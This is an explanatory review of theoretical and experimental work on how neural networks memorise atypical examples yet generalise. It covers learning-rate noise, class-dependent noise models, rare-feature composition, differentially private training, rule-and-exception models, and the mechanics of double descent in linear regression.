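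The first, P, is easy to fit but hard to generalise. A flat boundary separates the two classes, but the inputs are so noisy that finding the right boundary takes many examples. The second, Q, is hard to fit but easy to generalise. Its inputs point in one of three nearly identical directions, the middle one for the positive class and the outer two for the negative. No flat boundary can separate the classes, but there is so little noise that a network needs few examples to learn Q. Li, Wei and Ma call Q "memorizable", but many examples share it, so learning it is not label memorisation in Feldman's sense.

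In their informal version, 20% of the examples contain only P, 20% contain only Q, and 60% contain both.

With a small learning rate, the network quickly learns Q and fits the 80% of examples that contain it. The gradients from these examples then vanish, including those from the 60% of the dataset that contains both P and Q. The network has to learn P from the remaining 20%, and it overfits them because there are too few.

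With a large learning rate and noisy gradient steps, the network cannot learn Q at first. To separate Q's three similar directions, some filters must respond to one direction but not its neighbour, and the noise keeps disturbing those filters. The noise does not stop the network from learning P, which it learns from the 80% of examples that contain it. After annealing, the network learns Q from the 20% of examples that contain only Q, which are enough because Q is so regular.

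The theorems assume a smaller share of P-only examples. Of the N = d/κ² training examples in d dimensions, with κ small, a share p ≈ κ²/2 contains only P. That is about d/2 examples, too few to find a boundary in d dimensions. The test error is at least a constant times p with a small learning rate, and at most about pκ with a large rate followed by annealing, ignoring constants and logarithms. With κ = 0.1, p is 0.5%, and the large rate reduces the error by a factor on the order of ten. The proof adds Gaussian noise to each gradient step to imitate the noise from using small random batches in ordinary training.

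Li, Wei and Ma reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by adding a patch of 7 × 7 pixels that indicated the class. About 20% of the training images were ordinary photographs, 16% contained only the patch, and 64% contained both. With a small learning rate, the network learned the patch almost immediately. Its accuracy on photographs without a patch was 70%, compared with about 83% for a network trained at the same rate on the full, unmodified dataset. Since 84% of the training images in the modified dataset contained a photograph, the loss of data alone probably does not explain the 13-point drop. The network seems to have learned little from photographs that it could already classify by their patches. With a large learning rate, the network did not use the patch until annealing.

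If the benefit of a large learning rate comes from noise, adding noise directly should help a network trained with a small learning rate. Li, Wei and Ma added Gaussian noise to the inputs of each activation layer and reduced it during training. On the modified images, the network did not use the patch until the noise fell. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the same method raised the validation accuracy of a network trained with a small learning rate by 4.72%.

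## Can memorised detail help on new atypical examples?

In the signal-and-noise models described so far, memorised noise is useless on new images because it is designed to carry no information about the label. Bolatov and colleagues make this their main criticism of the theory of benign overfitting. In models like those of Cao and Frei and their colleagues, each class is a single noisy group, and only random label flips make the data hard to fit. A classifier that used the signal and ignored the flipped labels would predict new images at least as well as one that fits every training label. Such models can show that memorising does no harm, but not why a learner would need to memorise. Feldman's argument for that need depends on rare kinds of example, which these models leave out.

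### Noise that differs between classes

In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Xu and Chen drop the assumption that the noise is independent of the class. They keep the two patches and the ReLU network but allow more than two classes. An image of class k has a signal vector uₖ in one patch and a noise vector

ξ = Aₖζ

in the other. Here ζ is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and Aₖ is a fixed matrix that stretches them by different amounts in different directions. For example, the backgrounds of ship photographs might vary mostly in the colour of the sea and sky, and those of cat photographs mostly in the furniture. The noise averages to zero in every class, so it contains no fixed pattern. But its covariance AₖAₖᵀ, which describes how widely the noise spreads in each direction, differs from class to class.

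This difference makes memorised noise useful. After training, the filters for class k contain the noise vectors of that class's training images. The noise in a new image overlaps slightly with each of these vectors, and the overlap tends to be larger when both vectors spread in the same directions. The filters for class k therefore respond more strongly to a new image of class k than the other filters do. The sign of each filter's response is random, but ReLU discards the negative responses and the network adds up the positive ones. Xu and Chen prove that at least a tenth of the filters almost always respond positively, so a larger overlap gives a larger output.

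They measure this advantage with the *noise correlation ratio*. For class k relative to another class j, it is

Γₖⱼ = nₖ‖AₖᵀAₖ‖² / (nⱼ‖AₖᵀAⱼ‖²),

where nₖ is the number of training images in class k and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. ‖AₖᵀAⱼ‖² is also the average squared inner product between a noise vector from class k and an independent one from class j. The ratio therefore compares how strongly new noise from class k overlaps with the memorised noise of its own class and with that of class j. As in Kou and colleagues' model, the total response grows only as the square root of the number of images, so the squared ratio contains the numbers of images themselves.

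Under the theorem's conditions, gradient descent brings the training loss as close to zero as desired. The error on new images of class k then falls into one of three regimes:

- If nₖ²|uₖ|⁴ is well above nⱼ‖AₖᵀAⱼ‖² for every other class j, the network classifies nearly all new images of class k correctly. With two equally large classes and the same noise in both, this is Kou and colleagues' threshold again, up to a constant.
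- If Γₖⱼ is large for every other class j, the network classifies nearly all *atypical* new images of class k correctly, even if the signal is weak. Its error on them is at most the sum of exp(−cL²Γₖⱼ) over the other classes, where c is a constant and L measures how atypical the images are.
- If the signal is weak and the noise correlation ratio is also small, the network gets at least a constant share of the new images of class k wrong.

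The theorem does not cover the band between these regimes.

### Two classes with different noise

Suppose two classes have equally many training images. In class 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 3 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. In class 2, the two halves are swapped.

The average squared overlap between two noise vectors is the product of their variances in each direction, summed over all directions. A pair of directions, one from each half, contributes 9 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 82 if both vectors come from class 1, and 9 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 18 if one comes from class 1 and the other from class 2. The noise correlation ratio is therefore 82/18, or about 4.6. If both classes had the same noise, the ratio would be 1, and the memorised noise would favour neither class.

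Now suppose we add images to class 2 until it has four times as many as class 1. The ratio for class 1 falls to about 1.1, and for class 2 it rises to about 18. The filters for class 2 now contain four times as many memorised noise vectors, so their accidental response to an image of class 1 roughly doubles, while the response of the filters for class 1 hardly changes. Xu and Chen therefore predict that enlarging one class can lower accuracy on the atypical members of another. They relate this to earlier experiments in which networks did better on a minority group after researchers removed some of the majority.

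The prediction is plausible, but the theorem does not quite prove it. The upper bound on the error rises with the size of class 2, but the error itself could stay the same. If class 2 becomes so large that class 1 enters the third regime, the theorem does guarantee many errors on class 1 as a whole, though not specifically on its atypical members.

### What counts as atypical

Xu and Chen define atypical images using the trained network. An image of class k counts as atypical if its noise excites the filters for class k by at least about L times the usual amount. Retraining the network from different starting weights may therefore change which images qualify. Xu and Chen reply that such definitions are common. Memorisation scores, for example, also depend on the training procedure.

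A more serious problem is that the definition assumes part of the conclusion. Noise that strongly excites the filters for the correct class already pushes the network towards classifying the image correctly, so it is not surprising that the error bound improves as L increases. The definition excludes equally unusual images whose noise barely excites those filters. A photo of a cat in a laundry basket, unlike any cat in the training set, could easily be one of them.

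The useful detail in this model also comes from a noise covariance that all images of a class share, so it isn't specific to one example. It works much like a second, subtler signal, and Xu and Chen call it an implicit feature. Deleting one of 100 training images would hardly change what the network learns about it. The model shows that a network can benefit from fitting input noise, which answers part of Bolatov and colleagues' criticism. But it doesn't show the benefit that Feldman described, where a single stored example is the only source of information about its kind.

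### Simulations and real images

Xu and Chen simulated five classes with 100 training images each and 1,000 numbers per patch. They varied the noise correlation ratio by changing how widely each class's noise spread in one direction, while keeping a standard deviation of 0.5 in the others. Test accuracy rose with the length of the signal and with the ratio. At high ratios, accuracy was close to the best possible even with almost no signal.

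The highest ratio, 1,400, is extreme. By a rough calculation, it requires a standard deviation of about 28 in the special direction, if the special directions of different classes are perpendicular. The "noise" is then mostly a second feature with a random sign and size, and the theorem excludes noise so dominated by a single direction. The theorem also requires more than ten filters per class for every training image, whereas the simulated network had one per class for every five images. The simulations suggest that the effect extends beyond the theorem's conditions, but they don't test the theorem under those conditions.

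The experiments did confirm one of the theorem's less obvious predictions. More training images improved the network's accuracy when it could use the signal, but going from 10 images per class to 200 made no clear difference when the signal was negligible and the network had to rely on the noise. The theorem predicts the second result because adding images to every class in the same proportion leaves the noise correlation ratio unchanged.

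Xu and Chen scored real training images, without training a model, by how much removing each image changes the sum of squared entries in its class's covariance matrix. High-scoring images included scrawled MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 objects that were hard to recognise. Removing high-scoring images lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of low-scoring ones. This fits the theory, but a simpler explanation is that high-scoring images contribute much of the variety in a class, and most learning methods would lose accuracy without it, whether or not they memorise.

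### Learning a feature from one example

Zhou and colleagues come closer to Feldman's argument. In their linear model, a network can learn a rare feature from the only training example that contains it, then use that feature in combinations that do not appear in the training data.

Each example in the data is like a shop receipt, with a list of items and a total. The items are the features and their prices are the weights to learn. There are d possible features. Feature i is absent from an example with probability 1 − pᵢ, and otherwise has the value 1 or −1 (a refund) with equal probability. The frequencies pᵢ follow a power law, proportional to i^(−α), so a few features are common and most are very rare. Each example contains only a handful of features. Its label is the sum of their weights, each multiplied by the feature's value, plus a random error with standard deviation σ.

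Because the features far outnumber the training examples, many sets of weights fit the data equally well. Gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the *minimum-norm fit*, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

When σ = 0, this fit recovers the weights in two steps:

1. Many receipts list only common items, and there are more of these receipts than there are common items. Together they determine the price of every common item exactly.
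2. If a receipt lists some common items and one rare item, subtraction gives the rare item's price. If the total is £30 and the common items cost £22, the rare item costs £8. It doesn't matter if the item appears on no other receipt.

The second step fails if two rare items appear together on one receipt and nowhere else. The receipt then shows only the sum of their prices, and the minimum-norm fit assigns half of that sum to each item. Zhou and colleagues prove that when α is greater than 1, such cases are uncommon, and the fit recovers all the common features and all but a vanishing share of the features that appear in the training data.

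Memorising helps here because the model can combine the details it has stored. Suppose 100 rare items each appear on only one receipt, and no receipt contains two of them. By learning the 100 prices, the model can price any of the 4,950 possible pairs, none of which appeared in training. In Feldman's model, a stored example helps only with new examples of the same kind. The prices also count as memorised in much the same sense as Feldman's labels, because without the only receipt that includes an item, the model could not learn its price.

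With label noise, the learned price of an item seen once includes the error on its receipt, so its expected squared error is about σ², the variance of the receipt errors. Errors on different receipts are independent, so the expected squared error for a basket of t such items is about σ²t. If receipts are typically off by £0.50, a basket of four such items has an expected squared error of 0.25 × 4 = 1, or a typical error of £1.

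Zhou and colleagues state this σ²t bound informally. Their full theorem, which omits constants, multiplies the bound by ln d (about 9 for 10,000 features) and adds terms for the common features and for features that never appeared in training. The power-law version also requires α to be greater than 2. In simulations with 1,000 examples, 10,000 features and about five features per example, the error on rare features was roughly proportional to σ for most values of α. The error was larger at α = 1, where rare features appear together more often and subtraction works less well.

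### Adding up digits

A linear model adds up its features by design. To test whether neural networks can do something similar, Zhou and colleagues trained them to predict the sum of the digits in three MNIST images. In the 32,000 training examples, the digit 0 appeared more than 77,000 times and 8 only 955 times. The number of 9s varied between runs. Every test example contained a new image of a 9 and two other digits from 0 to 4, so most combinations were absent from the training set.

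The result depended on the network's architecture. Three of the networks did well on the new combinations. They passed each image separately through ResNet-18, a small version of ResNet, and combined the results only at the end. A fourth network did much worse. It took in the three images as if they were the colour channels of one picture, which mixed them from the first layer.

This experiment tests composition more than memorisation. The 9s in the test set were new images, so the networks had to recognise 9s in general, which they could learn from many examples.

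In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues chose ten images from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and assigned them the values 0 to 9. Each image appeared in exactly one training example, alongside other images. Every test example contained two of these ten, a combination that never occurred in training. The team trained each network with and without *weight decay*, a regulariser that shrinks the weights a little at every step and so makes single examples harder to fit.

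| How the network combines the three images | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up one number per image | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer on the features of each image | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer network on those features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the images from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

If these losses are squared errors, as in the theory, the first network's typical error was about 0.4 without weight decay and 1.7 with it. The fourth network's was almost 5 with or without weight decay, although it fitted the training set nearly perfectly. Memorising the images was evidently not enough without an architecture that could reuse them separately.

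The effect of weight decay is harder to interpret. The training loss stayed at 0.05 or less, but an average that low could still hide large errors on the ten Omniglot images. If the training set again had about 32,000 examples, a squared error of 20 on each of the ten would add only 0.006 to the average. So the networks with weight decay may have failed to learn these images at all, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. But weight decay also changes the rest of the network, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The test also reuses the same ten images, so it shows that a network can recall a stored image in a new context, not that it can recognise a new drawing of the same character.

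Composition can also spread mistakes. Zhou and colleagues note that memorising a rare feature may do harm if it is mislabelled or happens to occur alongside an unrelated one. If 100 items each appeared once, one wrong price would affect 99 of the possible pairs.

### Training that limits memorisation

If networks need to memorise atypical examples, a training method that prevents this should hurt performance most on the tail of the data. *Differentially private training* limits how much any single example can change the trained network. It clips each example's gradient, which means shortening it if it exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to every training step.

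Differential privacy guarantees that changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny extra allowance. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. This guarantee limits Feldman's memorisation score. Suppose that networks trained without a certain singleton guess its label correctly 10% of the time. If ε = 1, networks trained with it get it right at most about 27% of the time, so its score is at most 0.17. If ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, and the guarantee allows a score of almost 0.9. Clipping and added noise may still reduce memorisation at that setting, but the guarantee does not ensure it.

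*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method with Xu and Chen's class-dependent noise. Clipping slows memorisation by making each update smaller, and the privacy noise disturbs what the filters have already memorised. Both also slow the learning of the signal, but the privacy noise affects the signal less than the memorised detail because the signal lies along a single direction, while the detail is spread over many directions and the noise interferes in all of them. In the error bounds, the interference grows with √d for atypical images, where d is the number of dimensions, but does not grow with d for the signal. With 1,000 dimensions, a signal of length 1, a largest noise spread of 1 and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the interference in the bounds is about 12 times as large for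 atypical images as for the signal.

They conclude that private training raises the error on atypical images more than the overall error. The theorem supports this only indirectly, because it compares two upper bounds and the actual errors could be in a different order. Their experiments with ε = 8 give more direct evidence. In a simulation with a noise correlation ratio of 1,400, ordinary training learned the signal and memorised the noise to a similar degree, while private training memorised far less of the noise. They also ranked the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 by a version of Xu and Chen's score. Private networks were clearly less accurate on the highest-scoring images than on the lowest-scoring ones, while ordinary networks were about equally accurate on both.

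A rare feature can suffer even if the input noise is the same in every class. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, give each class a common feature and a rare one. In their upper bound on the test loss, the part due to privacy noise is proportional to

1 / (Λ × γ × F),

where γ is the share of the training data that contains the feature, and F is the feature's length divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise. The clipping factor Λ is smaller for examples with larger gradients, which lose more to clipping.

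In Xu and Chen's simulation, the strongest feature had length 4 and appeared in 44% of the data, while the weakest had length 0.5 and appeared in 11%. The weakest feature was a quarter as common and an eighth as long, which would make its privacy term 32 times as large. Clipping affects examples with the weakest feature less, which reduces the ratio to about 13. As Xu and Chen increased the privacy noise, the losses for the different features moved further apart, which is consistent with the bound.

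They also trained a network on MNIST with ε = 3 and found that the digits it misclassified were mostly badly written. This is weaker evidence than the comparison by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, which includes networks trained without privacy, because those networks would probably make more mistakes on badly written digits too.

Private training does not always stop a network from memorising. In *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025) study Cao and colleagues' original data model, in which the noise is independent of the label. Their private algorithm adds noise to the gradients but does not clip them. They prove that if ordinary gradient descent memorises the input noise and fails on new images, the private version does the same unless ε is extremely small.

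They also argue that private training needs a stronger signal. For the network to learn the signal, their theorem requires n × ε × SNR to be large, in addition to n × SNR^q. But it also assumes that ε is at least 1/√n, in which case the first condition follows from the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their simulation with q = 3 supports the claim better. At an SNR of 0.6, private training behaved much like ordinary training when ε was 5 or 1, but when ε was 0.2, noise memorisation no longer stayed below signal learning. Raising the SNR to 3 put signal learning above noise memorisation again.

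*Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* reports a case where private training predicts better than ordinary gradient descent. It also uses label-independent noise and gradients without clipping, but its activation function becomes a straight line for large inputs. For q = 3 and 1,000 training images, ignoring constants and logarithms, the result applies when the noise is between about 10 and 32 times as long as the signal and the dimension is large enough. In that range, ordinary gradient descent fits the training set by memorising noise and gets at least 11% of new images wrong, while private gradient descent can reach a low test error with early stopping. The researchers chose the task to show that such cases exist, and it favours private training because memorising this noise does not help on new images.

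## Can one network learn a rule and store the exceptions to it?

Sometimes a memorised label is worth keeping for its own sake, whereas in the models so far it has mattered only for its effect on new examples. English speakers form most past tenses by a rule, as in "jump" and "jumped", but they have to remember that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyse learners that have to learn a rule and memorise the exceptions to it. They find that a linear classifier has to sacrifice one goal for the other, while some more flexible models can recall every exception and still learn the rule about as well as their training method allows.

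### Label noise with a second score

Each input in the model is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers. A hidden list of weights w\* defines the rule, which labels an input x plus if the inner product of w\* and x is positive, and minus otherwise. Each training example gets the rule's label with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it is a *fact*, and its label is plus or minus with equal probability. The training data don't show which examples are facts. Two scores measure the trained learner's performance: its test error, which is the share of new inputs that it labels differently from the rule, and the share of training facts that it mislabels.

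The facts have random labels, which agree with the rule half the time, so the training set is statistically identical to one in which each label is flipped with probability ε/2. If ε = 0.1, about 5% of the labels contradict the rule. Work on benign overfitting does not penalise a model for ignoring the flipped labels, but the scoring here also measures recall of the facts. A model that learned the rule perfectly and ignored the exceptions would recall only half of them.

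The new scoring changes which models look good. Someone who cares only about test error can regularise to minimise it, even if the model stops fitting some training labels. The new scoring also counts the model's fit to those labels, and models with the same test error can differ greatly in recall.

Learning a rule and storing its exceptions don't conflict in principle, since a look-up table like Nikolaou's could store the training labels and use the best estimate of the rule for all other inputs. The question is how a single trained model can do both with one set of weights. Unlike Feldman's singletons, the facts are valuable only because of how the model is scored.

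### How a kernel divides the work

A *kernel* K(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel method makes predictions by comparing an input with every training example:

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

Training chooses the coefficients cᵢ, and the sign of f(x) gives the label. Regularisation here means a penalty of strength λ on large weights. With λ close to zero, the method fits the training labels as closely as it can, and a larger λ allows more errors on them. A very wide two-layer network that trains only its last layer is also a kernel method, and its activation function determines the kernel.

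Farné and colleagues study kernels that depend only on the overlap ρ between two inputs, which is their inner product divided by d. As in the earlier models, two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so their overlap is close to 0, while the overlap of an input with itself is about 1. The kernel's behaviour therefore matters only near 0 and near 1, and two numbers describe it:

μ₁² = K′(0) and μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0).

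The first is the slope of the kernel at zero overlap. The second is the similarity an input has to itself beyond what a straight line with that slope would give.

For a new input x, the prediction is μ₁² Σᵢ cᵢ ρ(x, xᵢ), leaving out a constant that does not affect the errors. This is a linear function of x and can represent the rule. For a training input xᵢ, the prediction also includes the term μ⋆²cᵢ, which changes the answer for that example and hardly affects any other, so the kernel can use it to store an exception. A linear model has μ⋆ = 0, so it can recall a fact only by changing the same weights that represent the rule.

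With the *square loss*, which penalises the squared difference between prediction and label, we can see exactly how the two parts share the work. Training settles on coefficients for which the prediction on xᵢ is

yᵢ − λcᵢ.

Subtracting the stored term μ⋆²cᵢ leaves yᵢ − (λ + μ⋆²)cᵢ for the linear part, which is the same function that a plain linear model would learn with a penalty of λ + μ⋆². How this total splits between λ and μ⋆² doesn't affect predictions on new inputs, but it strongly affects recall, because the kernel adds μ⋆²cᵢ back on training inputs, while λcᵢ remains as an error.

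Farné and colleagues calculate which total gives the lowest test error:

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

If μ⋆² is smaller than the right-hand side, λ must make up the difference, and the model fails to recall some facts. If μ⋆² is larger, the best λ is as close to zero as possible. Recall is then perfect, but the linear part is penalised too heavily, which raises the test error. The same λ gives both perfect recall and optimal test error only when μ⋆² equals the right-hand side. This λ is close to zero, and the test error is then the lowest that any of these kernels can reach with the square loss.

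The right-hand side does not depend on the amount of data, but it rises from 0.94μ₁² when 10% of the examples are facts to 5.3μ₁² when half of them are. Choosing the ideal kernel in advance would therefore require knowing roughly what fraction of the examples are facts.

These results describe the limit in which the number of examples n and the dimension d grow in proportion. Farné and colleagues derive them with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but is not rigorous. In their simulations with d = 3,000, the errors closely matched the predictions.

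### When one label in ten is a fact

Suppose ε = 0.1 and there are about 2.2 training examples per dimension. With so little data, even the best possible method has a test error of 20.08%. Farné and colleagues' formulas give the results below for the square loss. The erf and ReLU kernels correspond to networks with those activation functions, and the matched kernel satisfies the condition above with λ close to zero.

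| | μ⋆²/μ₁² | Test error, best λ | Facts forgotten, best λ | Test error, λ near 0 | Facts forgotten, λ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0 | 20.8% | 24% | 22.9% | 20% |
| Erf kernel | 0.09 | 20.8% | 17% | 22.1% | 0% |
| ReLU kernel | 0.36 | 20.8% | 1.3% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Matched kernel | 0.94 | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |

The four models are equally good on test error once λ is tuned, but the tuned linear model fails to recall about a quarter of the facts, while the tuned ReLU kernel fails on hardly any. The ReLU kernel can also recall all of them, but its test error then rises by 0.4 percentage points. With the square loss, the linear model cannot recall them all at any λ, because it has more than two examples to fit per weight.

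The *hinge loss*, used in support vector machines, is zero for an example once the output is on the correct side by a fixed margin. With λ tuned to minimise test error, the error is 20.94% for the linear model, 20.68% for the erf kernel and 20.31% for the ReLU kernel. The ReLU kernel comes within a quarter of a percentage point of the best possible error, and over part of the range of λ it combines nearly perfect recall with low test error. The linear model can now fit every fact if λ is close to zero, but no single λ gives it both high recall and low test error.

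With the hinge loss, though, no kernel reaches the lowest test error and perfect recall at the same setting. The lowest test error always requires some regularisation, which makes recall imperfect. The conflict is mild, because with λ close to zero the best kernels for the hinge loss do almost exactly as well as the best ones for the square loss. Perfect recall would therefore raise the test error by about half a point in this example.

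### More data, and questions the scores leave out

All these kernels learn the rule more slowly than the best possible method. When the number of examples per dimension, α, is large, the best possible test error falls in proportion to 1/α. With the square loss and any fixed share of facts, the kernels' test error falls only as 1/√α, whatever the kernel or the regularisation. Farné and colleagues conjecture the same rate for the hinge loss, based on numerical evidence. They leave open whether some neural network could reach the faster rate and still memorise the facts.

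The recall score also uses only the exact inputs from training. People rarely ask a question in the same words twice, and the theory cannot predict how well a kernel would recall a fact from a slightly altered input. Two kernels can have the same μ₁ and μ⋆, and therefore identical scores, but respond differently to altered inputs. When the overlap ρ between the altered and original inputs drops from 1 to 0.9, a kernel whose nonlinear part is proportional to ρ² keeps 81% of that part, while one whose nonlinear part is proportional to ρ¹⁰ keeps 35%.

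The model also leaves out facts that the learner has never seen. A system that applies a rule to those would give a plausible wrong answer. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), which studies rules and facts that share a limited information budget, describes hallucination as confidence that generalises from observed facts to statements that are not facts. Zdeborová encountered an example in 2025, in a conversation with ChatGPT where the idea for the Rules-and-Facts model came up. ChatGPT cited a nonexistent paper on similar work and attributed it to three real researchers.

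### When an exception distorts the rule

The facts in this model are random and numerous, so their effects on the rule mostly cancel. A single exception that always shifts the rule in the same direction can distort it more. Cheng and Lippl (2026) show this with a ranking task in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*. Suppose nine teams are ranked from 1 to 9. A model learns from the results between neighbours (1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and so on) and from one exception, in which team 6 beats team 4. It should remember the exception but still conclude that team 3 beats team 7.

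Their kernel model also has two parts. It gives each team a score and predicts a new result from the difference between two scores. For a pair that appeared in training, it can also add a correction specific to that pair. Scores alone cannot represent a loop in which team 4 beats team 5, team 5 beats team 6 and team 6 beats team 4. If corrections carry a large penalty, the model gives these three teams nearly equal scores and keeps the rest of the ranking intact.

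If corrections add little to the total penalty, the model can reduce that penalty by shrinking the scores instead. The scores of teams above the loop fall towards zero, and those of teams below it rise towards zero. If the scores move far enough, team 7 has a higher score than team 3, and the model predicts the wrong winner. Without the exception, such a kernel never makes this kind of mistake.

Stronger regularisation can cause the same reversal, because it also shrinks the model's scores. In the Rules-and-Facts model, by contrast, some regularisation often helps the model learn the rule. So whether regularisation protects a rule from its exceptions depends on what the exceptions are like.

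Cheng and Lippl also fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on rankings of this kind, using sports teams and poker hands. The models generally ranked pairs on the same side of the loop correctly. Results for pairs on opposite sides were inconsistent, and some models did worse than chance. When Cheng and Lippl retrained only the output layer, strong enough regularisation produced the predicted reversal between items 3 and 7.

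### Photographs and learned representations

Farné and colleagues built a version of their task from CIFAR-10. The rule is that cats are labelled plus and dogs minus. The facts are automobiles with random labels, which make up 20% of the training set. The test images are new cats and dogs.

The first experiment used the square loss and a standard kernel with an adjustable width. The width with the lowest test error was different when λ was close to zero than when λ was tuned, so the best kernel for recall was again not the best one for learning the rule. This is closer to what the theory predicts for the hinge loss than to what it predicts for the square loss. Two kernels with the same μ₁ and μ⋆ also behaved differently on the photographs, although the theory predicts identical results for Gaussian inputs. The theory can indicate what kind of trade-off to expect, but not how large it will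 be.

A kernel compares inputs in a way that is fixed before training, whereas a neural network learns its own representation of them. To isolate the effect of learning this representation, Farné and colleagues trained a two-layer and a four-layer network, each with about 2.7 million weights, on 6,144 images, including 1,228 automobiles. They then froze everything except the last layer and refitted that layer with different values of λ.

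With the two-layer network's random starting weights, the last layer could memorise the facts, but at the setting with the best test error it failed to memorise many of them. Training the representation improved both memorisation and test error without removing the trade-off between them. The trained four-layer network still reproduced the label of every automobile at the setting with the best test error.

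The four-layer network passes only 432 numbers to its last layer. Before training, these numbers were not enough to fit all the random labels, even without a penalty. After training, they were enough, so the earlier layers must have learned to encode information about individual automobiles.

Farné and colleagues say that their theory does not explain how training builds such representations, and that the experiment does not show that depth alone is responsible. The two networks also differed in other ways. For example, the shallow one first averaged over blocks of pixels, which discards fine detail. When the researchers instead trained whole networks with different penalties, they saw the same tendency, but several runs reached the time limit before settling.

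The photographs also make the task easier in one respect. Facts and rule examples come from the same distribution in the theoretical model, but in the photograph experiment every fact is a picture of a car and every test image shows an animal. A network that learns to tell cars from animals can store the car labels with little effect on how it classifies cats and dogs. Randomly labelling some of the cats and dogs would make the test harder.

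### Finding the rule inside a trained network

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (2026), Liu and Lu looked for the rule and the exceptions within a single trained network. Their task was addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, after replacing some of the answers with wrong ones.

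Networks trained on correct answers solve this task with weights that follow regular waves. Liu and Lu therefore kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights and deleted the rest. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered network was almost always right on new pairs, although the unfiltered network was not. The deleted part, used as a separate network, still reproduced many of the wrong answers but contributed little on new pairs. The original network had learned the rule, but its memorised answers interfered with the rule on new pairs.

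In the kernel model, the stored exceptions have almost no effect on new inputs, because new inputs are nearly perpendicular to the training inputs. In the addition task, however, each new pair shares its first number with about 56 training pairs and its second with about as many, so errors memorised for those pairs can probably affect the answer.

Liu and Lu's filter works because they knew what form the rule would take. They also tried ranking the neurons by how strongly they can influence the output and removing the weak ones, which doesn't require that knowledge. This improved accuracy on new pairs, but much less than the filter did. Many of the network's neurons carried some of both the rule and the exceptions.

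## How do these models produce double descent?

Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. Researchers have seen it when they make a model larger, give it more training data or train it for longer. Classical statistics predicts that test error will fall and then rise as a model grows, but it doesn't predict the second fall. Extra training data should lower test error, so the rise is surprising when data is added.

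Double descent comes from signal-and-noise models other than the two-patch ones, and these models define noise in different ways. In the two-patch theorems, adding data takes a network across a threshold, such as the one where n × SNR^q is about 1, from high test error to low, but the theorems do not predict any rise in error along the way. Their proofs also require more than n² dimensions for n examples. This excludes the case where the numbers of examples and dimensions are about equal, which is where the peak occurs in the simplest models of double descent.

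### One hypothesis for three curves

*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson and Lee, 2021) traces the peak to research on linear models in the late 1980s. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) credits Vallet and colleagues (1989) with what may be the first demonstration. Belkin and colleagues named the pattern in 2019 and showed it in neural networks, ensembles of decision trees and other models. Later that year, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found it in deep networks when they varied model size, amount of data and training time.

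They proposed a single explanation for all three, based on the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure, which is the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. This number grows with the size of the network and the number of *epochs*, or passes through the training data. Suppose a network can fit 20,000 images after 10 epochs and 80,000 after 100. If the training set has 50,000 images, their hypothesis predicts that test error will peak somewhere between 10 and 100 epochs, when the effective complexity passes 50,000. Well beyond that point, raising the complexity further should lower the test error.

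The hypothesis says where to expect a peak, but not what causes it. For that, linear regression is the best place to start.

### Why the error peaks in linear regression

In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, Nakkiran (2019) studies inputs made of d independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and the vector of true weights has length 1. Gradient descent starts from zero weights, so when there are fewer examples than dimensions it finds the minimum-norm fit, as in Zhou and colleagues' model of shop receipts.

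For large d, the expected squared error, beyond the σ² that no method can avoid, is approximately

(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n) if n is less than d, and

σ²d/(n − d) if n is greater than d.

The term 1 − n/d comes from directions that the training examples have not yet explored, where the model knows nothing about the true weights. The terms with σ² come from fitting the random errors in the labels. With 1,000 dimensions and σ = 0.1, the formulas give:

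| Training examples | Error from unexplored directions | Error from fitted noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1. Training on 900 examples reduces the error to 0.2, but training on 990 raises it back to 1.

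A model with two weights shows how a small error in a label can cause a large error in a prediction. Suppose its training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). The labels determine both weights exactly, but because the inputs are nearly identical, the second weight equals the difference between the labels divided by only 0.01. If the second label is too high by 0.1, the second weight is too high by 0.1/0.01 = 10. The prediction for a new input of (1, 1) is also too high by 10, a hundred times the error in the label.

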